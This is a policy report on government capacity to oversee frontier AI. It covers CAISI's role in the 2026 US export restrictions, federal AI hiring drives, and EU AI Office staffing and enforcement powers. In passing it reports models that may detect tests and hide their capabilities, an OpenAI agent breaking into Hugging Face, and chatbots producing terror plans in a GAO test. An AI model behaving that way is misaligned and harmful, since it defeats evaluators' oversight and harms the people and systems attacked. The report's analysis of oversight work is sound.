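The export restrictions of June 2026 are the best available test of what limits CAISI. The Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic take Mythos and Fable offline. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model only days before, so its work should have influenced this decision if it was ever going to influence one.

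It apparently made little difference. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the investor David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first discussions of Mythos, although he had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

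This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a lot of AI safety work. CAISI's results may have mattered in ways that officials kept secret. But the account is consistent with other events that spring.

Money alone would not have solved the problem in June, because CAISI had managed to run a test. More staff might have helped indirectly, since a larger centre could have tested the models weeks earlier and had a clear report ready before the argument began. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever evidence is already available.

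A lack of legal power explains even less, because the government could already stop the models and did so. AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet it seems to have more influence on its own government. Legal authority would matter more if a developer refused to cooperate. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but it rules out compulsory licensing.

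Some members of Congress want to make access to frontier models compulsory, but the new authority over these models might not go to CAISI. A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in November would have the National Security Agency review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

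H.R. 9363 would expressly deny CAISI regulatory power. It would also forbid any government body from using information a developer had shared with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. The rule should make developers more willing to share, but it could delay action in a case like June's. If CAISI found a serious danger while testing a model the developer had lent it, lawyers could argue for weeks over whether the Commerce Department was allowed to use the result to restrict the model.

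A lack of political standing was therefore probably what limited the centre most in June 2026. A lack of money limits routine testing more, because even a trusted centre can't examine every important model with 30 people. Each problem also makes the other worse, since good researchers have less reason to join a centre that officials ignore, and officials have less reason to listen to one that can test only a few models.

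Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political pressure. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the current text of H.R. 9363 would not have stopped the administration from removing Burns as quickly as it did in 2026, because it gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. Congress could add both, and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each assessment, without spending more money.

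## What became of the wider American drive to hire AI specialists?

The US government recruited just over 250 people in the first year of an "AI talent surge" that President Biden began in October 2023. By November 2026 it had brought in about 500 technologists through President Trump's US Tech Force. Between the two drives, it lost far more technology staff than it hired in either. In both, it mainly looked for people to use AI or modernise software in ordinary departments, and there is little sign that either drive helped CAISI much.

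### Ways to hire faster or pay more

An ordinary federal appointment takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies can legally skip some hiring steps or exceed some pay limits. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden, describes most of the ways they can do this.

| Route | What it bypasses | What limit remains |
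|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Scoring and ranking the applicants | It covers only listed occupations, and doesn't raise pay or shorten background checks |
| Temporary "excepted service" appointment | Public notice and some standard qualifications | It lasts at most four years |
| Special salary rate | Normal pay for a hard-to-fill occupation | The rate has a legal maximum |
| Critical position pay | Normal pay for a job needing extremely high expertise | The pay has a legal maximum |
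| Central digital service | Each agency's own search for candidates | Most tours of duty last one to four years |

In 2024 OPM, the federal personnel office, asked Congress to raise the limits on both kinds of extra pay.

Agencies don't always use the hiring powers they have. After Biden's order, only about 30% of advertisements for AI-related jobs used direct hire, which lets agencies skip ranking applicants. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) points out that agencies' personnel offices typically lack the capacity to focus on technical recruitment. Skipping the ranking helps little if the office can't judge applicants' machine-learning skills.

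None of these routes removes the need for a security clearance, which takes an average recruit two to six months or more. Agencies can grant an interim clearance when the first checks raise no concerns, but the Institute for Law & AI found that they seem to do this unevenly.

### The talent surge

The surge aimed to use AI in public services, write and enforce rules on AI, and support AI research. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 people by the end of September 2025, and said they needed over 350 more. The Defense Department planned to hire over 9,000, but that figure is hard to interpret because GAO had already found that the department could not say who should count as an AI worker.

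Applications for AI jobs at the central digital services rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people themselves and the digital services had added 22. Nearly all of those 22 were Presidential Innovation Fellows, who advise an agency for a year. The total had passed 200 by July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, and OPM (2024) put it at over 250 after a year.

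Government hiring slowed from about 34 people a month until the end of March 2024 to about 11 a month from then until October. At the slower pace, the total would have reached roughly 370 by the deadline, well short of 500. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending the surge early.

The definition of an AI hire was also broad. It included people in "AI-enabling" jobs, such as lawyers, economists or recruiters whose work supported the use of AI. Two of the digital services expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024, including 35 AI specialists and 51 people in AI-enabling jobs.

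The Department of Homeland Security planned a 50-person AI Corps and used direct hire to fill it. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported in June 2024 that members would look for ways to use AI against fentanyl trafficking, online child sexual exploitation and cyberattacks. By October the corps had more than 30 members, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The department may since have effectively disbanded the corps as a central unit. A March 2026 update to Werner's *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (2024) cites reports of this but does not name them, so it needs better confirmation.

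### Using AI and judging it

An engineer in the AI Corps might build a system that picks out suspicious parcels. She would need to know how often it missed fentanyl and how often it stopped harmless parcels, and she could check both against parcels that officers had opened. A CAISI tester who wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a weapon has no such record, and the model may detect the test and behave differently. A good engineer could learn the tester's job, but would need time and experienced colleagues.

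Some of the surge's recruits worked on oversight. The task force told Biden that these recruits had written policy on the safe use of AI in government, and that others would help make sure powerful models were safe. But the White House did not break down the 250 recruits by purpose, so outsiders can't tell how many could have tested a frontier model.

Employees who could build, test or audit AI might not have had the tools to do so. The task force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power they needed.

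### The losses of 2025

Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers left after Trump took office, and the government hired few replacements, for a net loss of about 16,700. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* reported these figures in June 2026, along with a net loss of 278,000 from the whole federal workforce. OPM's director had put departures at roughly 317,000 by November 2025, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*, but that count doesn't subtract new hires.

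The net loss of IT staff was about 67 times the number of people the surge had hired in its first year, though probably few of those who left were AI specialists.

The administration also closed 18F, a digital consulting office that built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. President Obama had founded the Digital Service in 2014 after the failed launch of a health insurance website. The DOGE Service still recruits people from industry for two-year tours, and in June 2026 it was working at a dozen agencies. However, the government has ended some of the old service's projects, including an online tax-filing system.

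In February 2025, the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. That number is equivalent to almost a fifth of NIST's roughly 2,700 current positions. The government-wide figures don't list NIST's losses separately, so they don't show how many people actually left the agency.

Dismissals of probationary staff fell hardest on new specialists because employees on probation have few civil-service protections. An agency normally has to give an established employee reasons and advance notice before dismissing them, and the employee can appeal. Probation usually lasts one year in ordinary civil-service jobs but can last two in the excepted service, one of the quick hiring routes that OPM had opened for AI staff.

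Someone who joined by that route on the first day of the surge could therefore still have been on probation when the dismissals began 15 months later. Anyone who had taken an ordinary job within the past year was also at risk of dismissal, and that group probably includes about 80 of the first 250 recruits.

Some recruits stayed. Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, graduated its largest class in July 2026. Those fellows probably joined in 2024, during the hiring surge.

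### How the Tech Force works

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 and aimed to have a first cohort of 1,000 by September 2026. Most recruits are early-career software engineers, data specialists and product managers. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets a term of up to two years for that department's fellows, which the department can extend to four. Fellows usually serve at the second-highest grade of the General Schedule. They have no right to another federal job afterwards, and the department can end their appointments early for "administrative reasons".

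*US Tech Force Launches to Hire 1000 Early Career Technologists*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, put salaries at roughly $130,000 to $195,000. That is good pay for a young engineer in most of America, but it would not tempt many senior researchers at a frontier AI developer.

Applicants take a technical test, and OPM reviews their résumés and interviews them. Those who pass go onto shared lists that any agency can hire from. OPM found candidates faster than agencies hired them. The lists held just over 700 people in mid-April 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By May, agencies had hired about 200, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. About 60 had started by June.

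Kupor (2026) told agencies that month, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that 911 Tech Force candidates were ready to be hired. He listed likely causes of delay, including unavailable interviewers, unconfirmed funding, security checks and questions about how to classify the job. A central recruiter can't resolve these problems for each agency, even if it can test a thousand engineers.

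The Tech Force had about 500 engineers working in government by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, had complained in a post in August that veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring, made it hard to hire through the Tech Force. The complaint led to him being temporarily placed on administrative leave.

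### Partner companies and their shares

OPM's launch announcement named 29 partner companies, including Google's public-sector arm, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Nine more joined in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Anthropic is on neither list. Partners offer training, nominate their own staff and agree to consider former fellows for jobs.

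A few managers come directly from these companies on unpaid leave. They can keep company shares they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department decided that such deferred pay is generally lawful, and OPM welcomed the opinion because it binds the whole executive branch.

That opinion settles only whether a manager may keep the shares. A separate criminal law limits the manager's work by barring federal employees from matters that directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. A manager with OpenAI shares could rebuild a passport website without much difficulty, but could not work on an official assessment of OpenAI's newest model. The law therefore causes the most trouble for the people who know the most about frontier models.

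### The dispute over the Tech Force

The administration argues that the government needs technical talent to modernise its systems and help America lead in AI. "This government has starved for talent," Kupor told the Digital Corps graduates. Only 7% of federal employees are under 30. Kupor says young technologists will bring newer ideas, and that a fixed term lets them serve without giving up a career in industry.

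Some evidence suggests that agencies value the recruits. The housing department's chief information officer called the candidates impressive and said he would hire 50 to 100 if he could. He works for the administration, so his praise alone is weak evidence. But agencies pay Tech Force salaries from their own budgets, so they probably wouldn't have taken 500 people they considered useless.

Critics, including former federal technologists, find it ironic that the administration is recruiting after driving so many people out. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) also raised questions about conflicts of interest among managers on leave from companies. By October 2026, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) was urging the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

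The departure of experienced staff is no reason to leave the jobs empty, but the critics are right that the hiring is small compared with the losses. Five hundred recruits equal 3% of the net loss of IT staff, and a newcomer on a two-year term can't quickly replace someone who spent 20 years learning how a benefits system works.

### The two drives on the same measures

| Measure | AI talent surge | US Tech Force |
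|---|---|---|
| Target | More than 500 by September 2025, excluding the Defense Department | 1,000 by September 2026 |
| People in post | More than 250 after 12 months | About 500 after 11 months |
| Average per month | About 21 | About 45 |
| Progress towards the target | About half, with 11 months left | About half, two months after the deadline |
| Who counted | Technical staff, and others whose work supported AI | Mostly engineers, data specialists and product managers |

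The Tech Force has therefore placed people in jobs about twice as fast, and a larger share of those jobs are probably technical. It also set itself a harder target. Nearly all of its recruits started after May, so its recent pace is faster than its average.

Neither government has published how many of its recruits can assess the risks of AI models, which would be a more useful measure. The Institute for Law & AI judged that the Tech Force focused more on modernising old systems than on evaluating frontier models, though it thought evaluation would suit the programme and attract good applicants.

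CAISI could presumably use the Commerce Department's rules to hire some fellows. But ten fellows at an assumed salary of $165,000 each would cost $1.65 million, about a sixth of the $10 million that Congress gives the centre. And in March the department was recruiting software engineers, data engineers and product managers, not researchers who design tests for deception. In November Kupor said he planned more recruitment for particular departments, like the existing programme for NASA. A small recruitment programme for model testing, with its own money, would do more for oversight than another few hundred general recruits.

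### Congress's own experts

Congress once had its own staff to explain new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment opened in the early 1970s and wrote about 750 studies under a board with equal numbers from each party. A new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, saving roughly $20 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so an appropriation alone could reopen it.

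Supporters have tried several times to restart the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for it, but the final spending law didn't include the money. Opponents can point out that the Government Accountability Office set up its own science and technology team that year. The old office often took more than a year to finish a study, and a report on a particular frontier model would be out of date by then.

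GAO has also begun reporting on how AI models behave. In late 2026, FedScoop reported GAO's finding that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had produced viable terror plans in a test. Congress would still benefit from a few specialists who could question CAISI and the developers in private, especially while CAISI isn't publishing its assessments.

Members of the House took a cheaper step on 19 November 2026, when they launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) describes it as the first in Congress to focus on AI safety. Its founders cited the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The caucus plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after such incidents, and to put congressional offices in touch with outside experts.

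Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Including the three co-chairs, eight of 29 are Republicans. Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the Great American AI Act together, have both joined, so the caucus might help sustain some cooperation between the parties.

A caucus can't replace a technical staff, though, because House rules give it no budget of its own. If a developer's engineers explained an accident, the members would need someone else to tell them whether the explanation made sense.

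A special committee on AI could hire AI specialists. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it in November to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

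## How is the European Union staffing the enforcement of its AI Act?

The European Union has given its AI Office strong legal powers but few people to use them. About 145 people worked there in August 2026, and only about 40 were in the unit that examines the most capable models. The European Commission expects to add about 40 enforcement posts in 2027. It also relies on a panel of 60 outside experts and on authorities in the 27 member states.

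### What the AI Office has to be able to do

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

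Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties to reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Hardly anyone is an expert in more than one or two of these. Each power also calls for a different mix of staff:

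| Power | What somebody has to judge | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Which test records ought to exist, and what a reply leaves out | Machine-learning researchers and lawyers |
| Evaluate a model | Whether it could help with an attack, and whether it is hiding what it can do | Machine-learning researchers, engineers, security specialists and scientists such as biologists |
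| Order a developer to reduce a risk | Whether a safeguard would work, and whether a milder one would do | Specialists in safeguards, and lawyers |
| Impose a fine | Whether the evidence would survive a challenge in court | Investigators, lawyers and economists |

The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. Staff must read the submissions and decide which to investigate.

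### How many people do the work

Early in 2024, the European Commission expected its AI Office to need about 100 people, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from the Commission's own departments. It did not expect extra money in the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027, according to Euronews (2024). By May, the Commission was promising that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The Office took roughly two years to reach that number.

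| Date | All staff | Staff examining the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| Late July 2026 | – | 36 or 37 |
| August 2026 | About 145 | About 35 |
| Late September 2026 | – | About 40 |

The figures for 2025 come from Euronews (2025) and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The figures in the next row are the most official, because they come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. She gave them to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could cope with models like Anthropic's Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity".

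Journalists counted slightly fewer people in the unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37. The August figures, from *EU blir världens AI-polis* in the Swedish Dagens PS, combine a Commission official's total with a researcher's estimate. The New York Times reported "about 40" in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A few departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, would explain the whole range.

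If just over half of a 40-person unit is technical, it has at least 21 technical staff. Transformer reported that AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. The emphasis on cybersecurity is useful after a summer of AI hacking incidents, but it may leave the Office with few people who could assess how much a model would help someone develop a biological weapon.

The Office's total staff of 145 is a poor measure of its enforcement capacity, because most of its units work mainly on other things. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for societal good". Only the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit work mainly on enforcement. Together they employed 71 people in late July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). That leaves between 30 and 35 in the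 compliance unit.

Politis also reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 positions to these two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports instead that the Office was already expanding by 38 people in July. Adding these 38 to the total could count the same positions twice, because the figure is close to both the number planned for 2027 and the number already in the safety unit.

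MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 people, but not all of them would be available to examine frontier models, because some of the growth will come with new duties. The hires are intended partly to centralise enforcement of the Act and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems.

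Outsiders want a much larger staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 people in the two enforcement units. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has accepted similar numbers for the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Virkkunen promised that the team enforcing it would reach 200, according to an article in the European Business Review.

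If testing one model thoroughly took 12 people three weeks, as in the hypothetical CAISI example earlier, 37 people could test three models at once. That would leave one person to read developers' safety reports, answer whistleblowers and write guidance.

### How the Commission hires

EU institutions usually recruit permanent officials through general competitions, which suit people who want a career in Brussels. For the AI Office, the Commission has also advertised directly for specialists. Transformer reports that two rounds in 2024 produced 27 "technology specialists". The new jobs in the enforcement units are contract posts, not permanent ones. They could suit a researcher who wants to work in government temporarily, but would appeal less to someone who would have to move a family to Belgium.

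Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. Under the same two assumptions about developers' pay as before, a researcher moving to the top of that range would take a pay cut of 62% from $312,000, or 85% from $800,000. The Commission can offer little more because its pay scales are rigid.

The pay gap with AISI is smaller after tax, because EU staff pay little tax. AISI's top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) after British income tax and national insurance. Someone on $120,000 in Brussels would keep a little less than that, depending on their deductions and allowances. Low pay therefore helps explain why the Office struggles to recruit from frontier developers, but it does less to explain why AISI has done so much better.

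Slow hiring probably explains more of that difference. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that recruitment takes several months and that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. (The institute helps fund Transformer's publisher.) AISI also started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, reported for the AI Office.

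Citizenship is another obstacle, though sources disagree about how strict the requirement is. Transformer says that everyone at the Commission must be an EU citizen. The Commission told Euronews that its rules allow it to employ other nationals under certain conditions, if the service needs them. Using the exception can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after critics including French President Macron objected.

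Informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities can also slow hiring, even when a qualified European has applied. Many European specialists have already left for the United States or prefer to work in London or Paris, according to Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface. AISI, by contrast, can hire technical staff of nearly any nationality and is based in London, where many of them already live.

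The Office has still attracted some strong people. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission early in 2025 and has since left, tportal reports. The Office has only a few dozen technical staff, so each departure matters. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needed to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

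### Two long vacancies

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, led the unit in the meantime. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the appointment on 19 December 2025, and Delescluse took over in January 2026.

Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience but had spent his career at the Commission on subjects such as telecommunications policy and mobile roaming charges. He had no direct experience of AI safety. This is less of a concern because the head of such a unit has to manage budgets, lawyers and negotiations with companies, and he has people like Möller to advise him, although it makes the lead scientific adviser's job more important.

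The job of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024. At one point the Commission looked for a candidate among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It announced Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its choice at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after the deadline and three days before its powers to enforce the Act began.

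Abate specialises in verification, which means checking mathematically that systems, including partly random ones, will behave as intended. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models. His background is unusually relevant, but he arrived too late to shape most of the preparations. The Office had no lead scientific adviser while it negotiated its code of practice for developers, chose its first technical staff and spent a year discussing safety with companies.

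### Sixty outside experts

The Act supplements the Office's staff with a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission decides how many experts to appoint after consulting a board of member states' representatives. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the number at 60 and said it would appoint them as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. It announced the members a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). They serve for two years and have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society.

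The panel's main power, under Article 90 of the Act, is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but ignoring one would be awkward. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf. Without this, the outside experts on the panel would have to rely mainly on what the company had published.

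Members must be independent of every AI developer and publicly declare their interests. These rules, like the American conflict-of-interest law, exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

The panel's 60 experts have other jobs, so they can't do as much work as 60 employees. If each gave the panel ten days a year (an invented figure), they would provide 600 working days, about as much as three full-time staff. They are much more useful for occasional questions, such as whether a developer's biology test resembles real laboratory work, than for running long evaluations. For long evaluations, Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Office would still need staff who could specify the test and check the result.

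### The member states

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot built on another company's model. They also share responsibility for enforcing the Act's bans, such as the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people.

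The Act required every member state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025 and to give them enough money and enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI. A year later, the European Commission still said that effective enforcement would depend on member states "ensuring that national competent authorities are properly designated and adequately resourced". This suggests that some had not finished, though the Commission did not say how many or which ones.

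Small countries have a particular problem because the number of experts an authority needs doesn't shrink in proportion to the population. Suppose Germany, with about 83 million people, and Malta, with a little over half a million, each spent €0.50 per resident on supervising AI, a rate invented for illustration. Germany would have about €42 million and Malta about €280,000. At €100,000 a person, including overheads, Germany could employ more than 400 people and Malta fewer than three. Malta's authority might receive fewer complaints, but its officials would still have to deal with chatbots, deepfakes and banned manipulation, and with legal challenges from companies that have large legal departments.

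Member states can call on the scientific panel for help, and the Act allows the panel to charge them fees. This is probably the best arrangement for a small authority, and it resembles the shared pool of experts proposed for British regulators. Centralising more enforcement in Brussels would also relieve small countries, but it would add work for an AI Office that is already short of staff.

The EU has given national authorities more time by postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems. The rules will apply from December 2027 to systems for certain uses, including some in law enforcement, and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Governments that recruit during the delay will be much better prepared than those that wait for the new deadlines.

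### The first formal requests

The Office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

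Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date may be when the AI Office sent the requests, rather than when it made them public.

Sending letters is a natural way for a small office to begin, because writing to 30 companies takes far less work than evaluating one model, and the companies have to do most of that work. Reading the replies is harder, since the compliance unit has roughly one person for each company that received the second set, and those people have other duties.

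The AI Office's first requests for information are weak evidence of a staffing limit, because a large office would probably have begun this way too. Under the Act, the Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, so it makes sense to ask for the information first. The Commission also says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer discuss the developer's safety practices, and to use formal powers only if these fail. By its own account, the Commission had "established the structures and competencies needed" for enforcement before August.

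According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Politico reported in spring 2026 that some of the Office's officials thought it had too few staff and too little authority within the Commission to respond to a major crisis. At that time the Office had talked to Anthropic about Mythos but had not obtained access, although AISI had already tested the model. More staff would not have solved that problem, because access was still voluntary. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, so a shortage of testers is now more likely to hold the Office back.

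The Act itself can also limit enforcement. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could do much about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Even with 200 investigators, the Commission might hesitate to fine an American AI developer if it expected retaliation from the US. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

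Campaigners want the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Office against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control, because it should not choose which risks to examine based on headlines. With 71 people in the two enforcement units, the Office can't fully satisfy both. A published, independent evaluation of a frontier model would be much better evidence of its technical capacity than another round of letters.

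## Can governments borrow expertise without losing their independence?

Governments can borrow much of the expertise they lack, as long as they employ enough specialists of their own to choose outside experts and check their work. The main dangers are that an outside expert depends on the company being examined, or that officials can't tell good advice from bad.

| Arrangement | Who pays the expert | Who sees the developer's data | Who can end the job |
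|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The home employer, the government or both | The agency, including the borrowed expert | The agency or the home employer |
| Charity-funded fellowship | A charity, usually through a non-profit | The fellow sees what the host office shares | The host office, or the non-profit that pays the salary |
| Evaluator hired by the government | The government | The evaluator and the agency, if the developer or the law gives them access | The government |
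| Evaluator hired by the developer | The developer | The evaluator, and others only as far as the contract or the law provides | The developer |
| Licensed auditor | Usually the developer | The auditor and the licensing agency | The developer by changing auditors, or the agency by revoking the licence |
| Shared testing between countries | Each government pays its own staff | The institutes taking part | Each government, for its own staff |

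### Secondments and fellowships

American law makes it easier for federal agencies to borrow a professor than a company engineer. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. Companies are not eligible, so an OpenAI engineer would have to resign or take unpaid leave, as some managers in the US Tech Force do.

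An engineer recruited from an AI developer and a professor recruited from a university may both expect to return to their old jobs. The engineer has the more obvious conflict of interest, but professors can depend on developers too.

Charity-funded fellows raise a different worry. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit Open Philanthropy had helped to start. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought some remedies for catastrophic risk, such as licences for developers, would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI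 $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it supplied expertise and did not promote a policy agenda, and that its donors had no part in choosing or placing fellows. Even if this is true, the critics could still have a point, because a programme that advertises for people interested in AI risk will attract people who worry about it. They will probably raise it with their senators without being told to by a donor.

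Later events don't suggest that the fellows captured Congress. In a bipartisan roadmap published in May 2024, four leading senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and did not propose licensing developers. Congress had not passed a licensing law by December 2026. But fellows could have influenced hearings, briefings or early drafts in ways that don't show in the final laws. A fairer test would compare the bills and hearing questions of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that didn't, but nobody seems to have published one.

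### Two kinds of audit

Some auditors check whether a developer kept its promises, while others judge whether the promises were good enough. A developer that promised in its safety plan only to ask its model ten questions about anthrax could pass the first kind of audit by asking them.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require both kinds from the biggest companies. The revenue and spending thresholds below cover the previous 36 months.

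| Type of developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | No compulsory audit |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | The yearly audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

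For the yearly audit, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff. But it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which would make it harder to check a long technical report against the underlying data.

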